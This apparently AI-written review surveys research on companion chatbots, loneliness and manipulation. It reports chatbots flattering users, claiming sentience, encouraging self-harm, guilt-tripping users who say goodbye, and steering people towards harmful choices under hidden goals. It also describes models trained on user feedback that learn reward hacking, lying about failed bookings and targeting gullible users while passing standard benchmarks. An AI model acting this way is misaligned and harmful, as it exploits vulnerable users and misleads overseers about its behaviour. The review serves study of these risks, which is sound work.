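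The study also can't show what caused what. The researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether it fell before or after chatbot use rose. A man whose closest friend moves away may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company, and his answers would still fit the researchers' theory. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also dropped out, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the adjustment can't show what happened to the people who dropped out.

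### Conversations that spiral

Averages can hide rare but severe harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. One had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

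The researchers used a language model to sort the messages into 28 categories and checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. It also flattered users persistently, and in more than a third of its messages it described the user or their ideas as having grand significance. For example, it told one person that an idea would become "multibillion-dollar IP".

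After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in conversations that already absorbed them.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of their replies, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. In some other conversations, they encouraged violence against other people. Deaths after long conversations with chatbots have led to lawsuits.

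These logs show what a chatbot can do to a vulnerable person over months. They can't show how often it happens, because the researchers chose people who had been harmed. They also can't show which of the chatbot's behaviors led to harm, because they don't include a comparison group of heavy users who were unharmed. Most of the messages whose source the researchers could identify came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, but the researchers found flattery and delusions in conversations with GPT-5 too.

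### Losing a companion

Several of the 19 users feared that the company would erase their chatbot, and devised rituals and coded messages to preserve its personality. Companies change or withdraw companions. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before replied "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. About a month later, the company let existing users restore their old companions.

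De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared Reddit posts from before and after the update and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterwards. They also surveyed 101 active users, who felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. These users expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet. They were recruited from Replika forums, so they were probably more devoted than most users. Users also complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but according to De Freitas they showed weaker signs of loss than Replika's users had.

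*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments to study how people reacted to 19 changes to chatbots. It compared the two weeks after each change with the three months before it, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. After a typical change, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2% would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, and its 95% interval includes no change.

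The reaction was worse when a change cut off part of the relationship, for example by removing a model or banning romantic conversation. The odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, adjusted for earlier levels, were at first 46% higher after such a change than after one that left the relationship intact. Loneliness rose more sharply when companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

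These are changes in what forums discuss, not in anyone's diagnosis, and upset users may post more than contented ones. Do and colleagues also selected most of the events partly because users had complained about them, which probably makes the typical change look worse than it is. Half of the 30 changes they catalogued had a safety or legal reason, and removing a feature to protect users can distress people who depend on it.

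### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked different people about different periods, and compared them with different alternatives.

| Study | Users | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Online volunteers | 15 minutes | Loneliness beforehand | Less lonely afterwards |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Online volunteers | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
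| Kirk and colleagues | UK public | 4 weeks | Colder chatbot | No difference in health, more attachment |
| Fang and colleagues | Online volunteers | 4 weeks | People who used it less | Heavier users lonelier and more dependent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | 1 year | People less engaged with chatbots | Slightly lower well-being |

The sharpest apparent contradiction in the findings comes from measuring loneliness over different lengths of time. A chatbot can make people feel less lonely for an evening without making them less lonely in general, because a good conversation doesn't give them more friends. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found something similar when they sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more cared for, but loneliness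 differed only weakly between the groups.

The trials also tested only five to fifteen minutes of use a day, while some of the 19 harmed users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The trials are therefore weak evidence about the effects of heavy use, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to use a chatbot that much.

The hardest difference to resolve between the studies is the type of user. Trials gave chatbots to people who mostly hadn't sought a companion, and found little average effect on loneliness or health. The Character.AI study followed people who had chosen one, but couldn't separate the chatbot's effects from those of whatever led them to choose it. An average near zero could also mean that chatbots help some people, such as a housebound widow, and harm others, such as a teenager who stops seeing his friends.

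A more informative trial would recruit established heavy users and ask a randomly chosen group of them to cut down. If that group became less lonely and saw more of other people, that would be good evidence that heavy use had been contributing to their loneliness and isolation. They would need to cut down gradually, because suddenly losing a companion could cause distress and make the chatbot look more beneficial than it was.

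## When does adaptation become manipulation, and how well does it work?

Adaptation becomes manipulation when a system influences people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons. In experiments, chatbots have kept people talking after they said goodbye and steered them towards bad choices, usually while seeming helpful. It is less clear that knowing a person's age, politics or personality makes a chatbot more persuasive, and hardly anyone has tested whether knowing their mood does.

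### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing someone's reasoning. Suppose that at midnight a companion app infers from a woman's messages that she is lonely. It shows her a helpline number and, a few minutes later, offers her a paid subscription.

In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The subscription offer fits this definition if the app timed it for a lonely moment and the woman doesn't know that. The helpline also depends on an estimate she may not know about, but it doesn't exploit her loneliness. If the app told her it was making the offer because she seemed lonely, the influence would no longer be hidden and wouldn't count as manipulation. That seems too lenient, because she might be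 just as lonely and just as likely to pay.

Robert Noggle argues that manipulators try to induce a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to the situation. This includes guilt trips, which are often open. On this view, the helpline message is acceptable if it is true. The subscription offer is manipulative if the app says it will be heartbroken without her, because that is false and could make her feel guilty about a piece of software. But a plain notice of the price induces no error, even if the app sends it when she is least able to judge it. Noggle could reply that the timing makes her loneliness influence the decision more than it should.

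In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when the person exerting it doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to the other person. By this standard, the app's offer is manipulative if the app makes it only because lonely people tend to buy at midnight, even if the wording is honest. The helpline is manipulative too if the developer keeps it only because people who see it are more likely to renew.

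Klenk's account suits adaptive systems because it doesn't require showing that the software intends to deceive. An investigator could look at the software's objective instead. The drawback is its breadth, since it also covers much ordinary advertising and perhaps the music in a shop.

On all three accounts, an offer is manipulative if it is secretly timed, misleadingly worded and chosen only because it sells. An honest offer that reaches someone at a weak moment is harder to judge. Shops and salespeople can rarely identify such moments, but an app that estimates its users' moods could look for them every night.

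### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can wrong people even when it does them good. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process, which comes from undermining someone's ability to reason, from harm in the outcome, which depends on what the person then believes or does. If a chatbot invents a story to frighten the lonely woman into calling the helpline, the process is harmful even if the call helps her. Honest advice that turns out badly harms her only in the outcome.

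Researchers can measure the process of manipulation, by counting guilt trips in a chatbot's messages, or its outcome, by recording what users decide. The distinction also matters in law, since the EU's AI Act bans manipulative systems only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### When users say goodbye

A user who says goodbye to a companion app clearly signals that they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined records from three chatbots and found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations. The share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

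The researchers then tested 200 goodbyes on each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

They reported manipulation in 37% of replies from five apps, which De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 27% at Character.ai and 14% at Chai. The 37% figure covers 1,000 of the 1,200 replies because it excludes Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, which produced no manipulative replies. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.

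In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it said it would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss. In 13%, it described holding the user back or refused to let them go.

These results show what users may encounter, but not that the companies planned it. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of these may have been written as jealous lovers or villains. A friend might also say some of the milder replies, such as "You're leaving already?"

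To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran three experiments with about 3,500 American adults in total (the paper's summary gives 3,300). In the main one, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a ready-made goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional company's chatbot and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

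| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 (not significant) |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 (not significant) |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

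De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. On average, their results show nearly 16 times as many messages, 7 times as many words and 6 times as much time. These ratios are large partly because people who got a neutral reply hardly ever continued. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

That reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and people had to answer to find out what it was. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need a close relationship. But the researchers had told Jessie's users when to say goodbye, so they may not have wanted to leave, and people who have to be somewhere else may be harder to delay.

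The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect. Anger was linked to more messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not to more time, perhaps because people sent a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. This part of the evidence is weaker because people rated their feelings after the extra conversation, which could have affected their memories.

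Many people were simply being polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found courteous replies in 43%. In 75%, the person repeated that they were leaving. One person whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening.

The risk to companies depends on the tactic. People who read the clingy or coercive replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The hint kept people talking longest and had no significant effect on any of these measures. A company that tested all five replies and counted both minutes and complaints would probably choose the hint. But these were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and only the companies' own records could show whether real users leave.

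In an April 2026 talk, De Freitas (2026) said that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they sense a manipulative motive. However, in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says that people are "not very good" at detecting the hint. The experiment suggests that they notice it to some extent, since participants rated it as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

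These results suggest that manipulation doesn't have to be secret. When the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, the pressure was obvious, yet people stayed four times as long as they did after a neutral reply. Noggle's account of manipulation covers the reply in which Jessie claims to need the user. Klenk's covers all five replies if the developer keeps them only because they prolong conversations.

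### Assistants with a hidden goal

A chatbot can also manipulate people while giving them advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people. Each person considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

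People rated the options, discussed them with one of three assistants and rated them again. The first assistant tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the helpful assistant and 42% with either manipulative assistant, with or without the list. In the financial scenarios, about 60% switched with either manipulative assistant. The paper reports both 28% and 36% for the helpful assistant in those scenarios, but the gap is large with either figure.

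The list of tactics made little difference to people's choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulating people takes only a hidden objective and no special expertise. The experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because the developers had designed the simpler assistant to influence people covertly and the language model could choose its own tactics. An assistant that only earned a commission might behave differently.

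Most people didn't realise they were being manipulated. In the emotional scenarios, 86% of those who used the simpler manipulative assistant found it helpful, almost the same as for the honest one (87%). Only 8% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. The assistant with the list relied mostly on making people feel good, a tactic it used in 46% of its replies in emotional scenarios. It used guilt in only 5%. A user watching for clinginess could miss manipulation that takes the form of warm agreement, such as telling her she was right to stop speaking to her sister.

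The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress. Someone in a real quarrel might resist bad advice because they care more about the answer, or accept it because they are upset.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used more everyday requests. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom choose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. People rated their agreement with a related statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it. Others had a hidden goal meant to benefit the user, or no hidden goal.

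A harmful hidden goal doubled the odds that people's beliefs moved in the harmful direction. Across all versions, beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, and a smaller study with Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost the same average. But it is debatable whether some of the "harmful" beliefs are harmful. For people who said they were lonely, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Given the trials of therapy chatbots, coming to agree more with that statement isn't obviously a mistake.

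The study also casts doubt on a common way of looking for manipulation. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score every conversation using other researchers' methods for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. When the researchers instead asked language models to predict people's final beliefs, the predicted changes correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46. A company that scans its chatbot's messages for guilt trips could therefore miss the conversations that change people's minds most.

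These experiments kept the goal secret, so they can't show whether disclosing it would protect people. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was always better, though not obviously so. Participants earned more if they chose well, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). A chatbot that recommended the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that recommended the worse fund reduced them by almost 30.

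Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. People can learn from a disclosure that an adviser has a motive to mislead them and still not know whether the advice is wrong. If they can't compare the funds themselves, they may follow it anyway. Paid human advisers also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

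The largest experiments on manipulation by a chatbot tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering finance, public policy and health. Participants chose between two fictitious investment funds, gave their view on a policy such as police use of facial recognition, or compared two fictitious food supplements.

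The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three sources of information, all of them one-sided:

- A set of cards presented arguments or reviews that favoured one option.
- A chatbot had a hidden goal of promoting one option, with instructions not to deceive people or invent facts.
- A chatbot had the same hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

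Afterwards, people gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their study payment. The table shows some of the results. The switching figures include only people who had initially leaned the other way, and significance refers to the comparison with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
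|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested some of their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated some of their bonus | 12% | 15% (not significant) | 15% (not significant) |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% (not significant) | 55% |
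| Health: gave up some of their bonus for a trial supply | 10% | 10% (not significant) | 11% (not significant) |

The paper reports these effects as odds ratios, which can sound larger than they are. Of the people who had initially preferred the other fund, 327 switched and 175 didn't after talking to the chatbot told to manipulate. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't. The odds ratio is:

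$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx \frac{1.87}{0.54} \approx 3.4$$

The odds of switching were 3.4 times as high, but the share of people who switched was less than twice as high (65% compared with 35%).

The chatbots had the strongest effect in finance and the weakest in health. This may be partly because the cards in the health studies, which contained reviews by supposed users, changed more minds than the cards on finance or policy did. People also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety rules on health may have made it stick more closely to its instructions.

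The difference between the chatbot and card results doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation. Unlike cards, a chatbot can answer questions and respond to objections, and people may change their minds because of good arguments. A chatbot that argued openly for one side would have been a better comparison.

Comparing the two chatbots shows more clearly what manipulative tactics add. In the policy studies, a language model checked the chatbots' messages for eight such tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of messages from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of messages from the other. Yet the two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in those studies. In finance and health, the chatbot told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing preferences than the other did, and it also persuaded more people to switch supplements.

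Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the model that detected the tactics agreed with human raters 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

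Results differed by country on every measure. Indian participants were more likely than British and American participants to act on their views about policy and health, for example by donating, though their existing views strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate and to become surer of their views on policy.

The researchers conclude that findings about manipulation in one country may not apply in another. This is sensible, but their comparisons between countries combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who read cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate in either case. To show that they were more susceptible to the chatbot, the researchers would have to compare the chatbot's advantage over the cards between countries.

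### Does it help to know the person?

In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could make messages more persuasive by tailoring them to the reader. In a set of studies with 1,788 people, they asked it to write advertisements and political appeals suited to particular personality traits, political views or moral values. People found messages that matched their own profile more persuasive, even though the researchers often gave ChatGPT only a short description of the trait.

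Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of moving the participant towards its side were 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without them, it had no significant advantage. But the study mainly compared GPT-4 with human opponents, rather than GPT-4 with and without the facts, so the difference between these two results is weaker evidence about tailoring than it appears.

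In a much larger study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the conversations had little effect, changing opinions by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale. A model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts and claims it offered. The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate.

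| Study | What the model knew | What it did | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | A trait or value | Wrote a short message | Rated more persuasive |
| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | Age, education, politics and similar facts | Debated the person | Beat human opponents only with these facts |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Personal details and views | Held a conversation | Under one point |

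Akbulut and colleagues point out that such studies define and carry out personalisation differently. The format being tailored probably matters too. A short advertisement makes one appeal, so choosing the right one helps. In a conversation, the model can respond to whatever the person says, so even the "untailored" version is partly tailored. If the model also supplies plenty of facts, knowing someone's age may add little. The studies also measure different outcomes, and finding an advertisement persuasive is easier than changing one's mind about immigration.

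Two results from chatbot research are consistent with the small effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, giving language models a person's demographics and personality scores mostly didn't improve their predictions of how much that person's beliefs would shift. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot access to earlier chats didn't make it more engaging or likeable.

Tailoring might work better if it were based on how a person makes a particular decision. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that an AI system could steer users by matching its explanations to the criteria they care about, even when those explanations are plausible but wrong. A woman choosing a therapy app mainly for privacy might hear only about its encryption, not its price or results.

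### Tailoring to a mood

Age and personality change slowly, but the app in the midnight example responds to how someone feels at that moment. Studies have rarely tested this kind of adaptation. The farewell experiments gave every user the same reply regardless of mood, and Sabour and colleagues tested emotional decisions, but in imaginary situations. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance, mental health and highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people among the areas that still need study.

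Research ethics partly explain the gap, because researchers can't easily justify finding lonely people and trying to exploit them. Companies face fewer obstacles to running experiments on their users. In the best-known example, Facebook hid some of friends' positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012, then counted emotional words in what those users wrote. It published the results in 2014 with researchers from Cornell University.

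People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand. The largest effect size in the study was 0.02, compared with an average of 0.31 for therapy chatbots on depression. The researchers argued that even tiny effects matter on a service with hundreds of millions of users. But word counts are a crude measure of emotion, and people who saw gloomy posts may have shared less of their own good news without feeling worse.

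The public reaction was mostly about consent, since Facebook had relied on its general terms of use and hadn't asked anyone to take part. The journal later published an expression of concern.

The Facebook experiment is weak evidence of what a chatbot could do with an estimate of someone's mood. Facebook changed which posts people saw regardless of how they felt, and it wasn't trying to get them to do anything in particular. A companion app can write a message for one person and respond to her answer.

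Such an app could profit from mood estimates even if they were often wrong. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 midnight users are lonely, and 3% of lonely users would buy a subscription if offered one, compared with 1% of the others. A detector that classified 70% of each group correctly would flag 1,400 lonely users and 2,400 others. If the app made the offer only to them, it would sell about 66 subscriptions. If it made the offer to 3,800 users chosen at random, it would sell about 53.

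Nearly two-thirds of the users the detector flagged would not be lonely, so it would be a poor basis for sending anyone to a doctor. But it would still raise sales per offer by almost a quarter, and mistakes would cost the company very little.

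## Why do systems learn to exploit emotion, and what can designers do about it?

A chatbot can learn to exploit its users' emotions even if nobody at the company wants it to. During training, developers reward models for winning approval or continued use. Some people approve of flattery or keep talking to a chatbot that seems to need them, so training reinforces that behavior. Designers can change the reward, test for harm or help users spot it, but few of these remedies have good evidence behind them.

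### Training on approval

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare two replies and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to increase its average reward:

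$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the chatbot π's reply, and r is the reward for that reply. A point of reward counts the same whether the reply got it through flattery or good advice.

Training on human ratings works well when a rater can see at once whether an answer is right, as with computer code. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that it fails for questions about relationships or hard decisions, where what people want to hear often differs from what would help them and the rater never learns how the advice turned out.

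Companies can also train on the reactions of ordinary users. Meta tried this with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can attach a heart to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

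| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training the chatbot on users' heart reactions made it sound more cheerful and use more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But people often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so the chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version said "Bye!" after every message while the user was still typing. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

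The same training process could produce both a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye and a companion app that begs people to stay. Rewarding a system for heart reactions from users encourages warm endings, while rewarding it for minutes of use would encourage it to prolong conversations indefinitely.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more of what these simulated users liked and less of what they disliked, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

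| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Hiding the fact that the booking had failed | To lie, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

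The original model had rarely behaved in these ways, except in the advice setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

Most people in therapy would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with a mix of users in which only a few were "gameable", meaning that they did reward such encouragement. Background notes contained hints that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice.

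For example, suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, and that 98 users in 100 like honest advice while the other two like encouragement. A chatbot that is honest with everyone scores an average of 0.96, and one that encourages everyone scores −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it likes scores 1.00, so training favours learning to do this. Williams and colleagues found that the notes didn't have to mention gullibility, because the chatbot could pick up on other differences between the groups.

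Their attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but no version of this filter worked in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

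Ordinary tests did little to reveal the harmful behavior. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores of other harmful versions without making them much safer in therapy conversations. Reading a sample of conversations could also miss the problem, since a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including no gameable users (0.98<sup>50</sup>). When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

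The study shows that feedback can teach a model to target vulnerable people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, and they call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. Commercial developers combine user feedback with other rewards, which may limit the damage.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI discovered in April 2025 that other rewards don't always limit sycophancy enough. On the 24th and 25th, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

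The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the flattery worse.

Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on the company's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

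In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models already warned against sycophancy. A written rule evidently isn't enough if training rewards models for breaking it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

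OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when trial users liked the model. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI made it warmer and brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

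### Why the market doesn't fix it

People tend to prefer the models that flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points across three sets of questions. One set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

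The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In the imagined disputes, people who got endorsement were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, than those who met disapproval. In the real conflicts, they were 10% less willing. People who got endorsement also felt more certain that they were right, rated the replies as better and were more willing to come back for similar advice.

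The experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may exist because disapproval made people more willing to apologise. That would be good for people who were at fault, but in the real conflicts the researchers couldn't know who was. Still, a neutral, machine-like tone influenced people's judgements as much as a warm one, so developers can't solve the problem just by making flattery sound less friendly.

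Models have also become warmer. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking across 100 models rose by 0.95 points a year from 2023 to 2025 on their ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). GPT-4.1 scored the models' replies to 100 prompts, so the trend depends partly on how one model rates warmth. The cause is unclear. Training on approval would produce this pattern, but companies may have chosen warmer personalities on purpose.

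Companies may be overestimating how much users want this warmth. Its appeal faded during Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. A company that compared two personalities after one conversation would have found the warmer one's advantage to be nearly three times as large as it was at the end of the trial.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid manipulation, since people who notice it may leave. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, coercive and needy replies made people want to quit the app, and the best predictor of such reactions was how manipulative a reply seemed. One participant in an earlier experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others described the chatbot as "clingy" and "possessive".

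But the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which kept people talking longest, carried no such penalty. Customers' anger works much like the filter in the booking experiment, in that it discourages obvious manipulation but not subtler kinds.

### Rewarding what happens later

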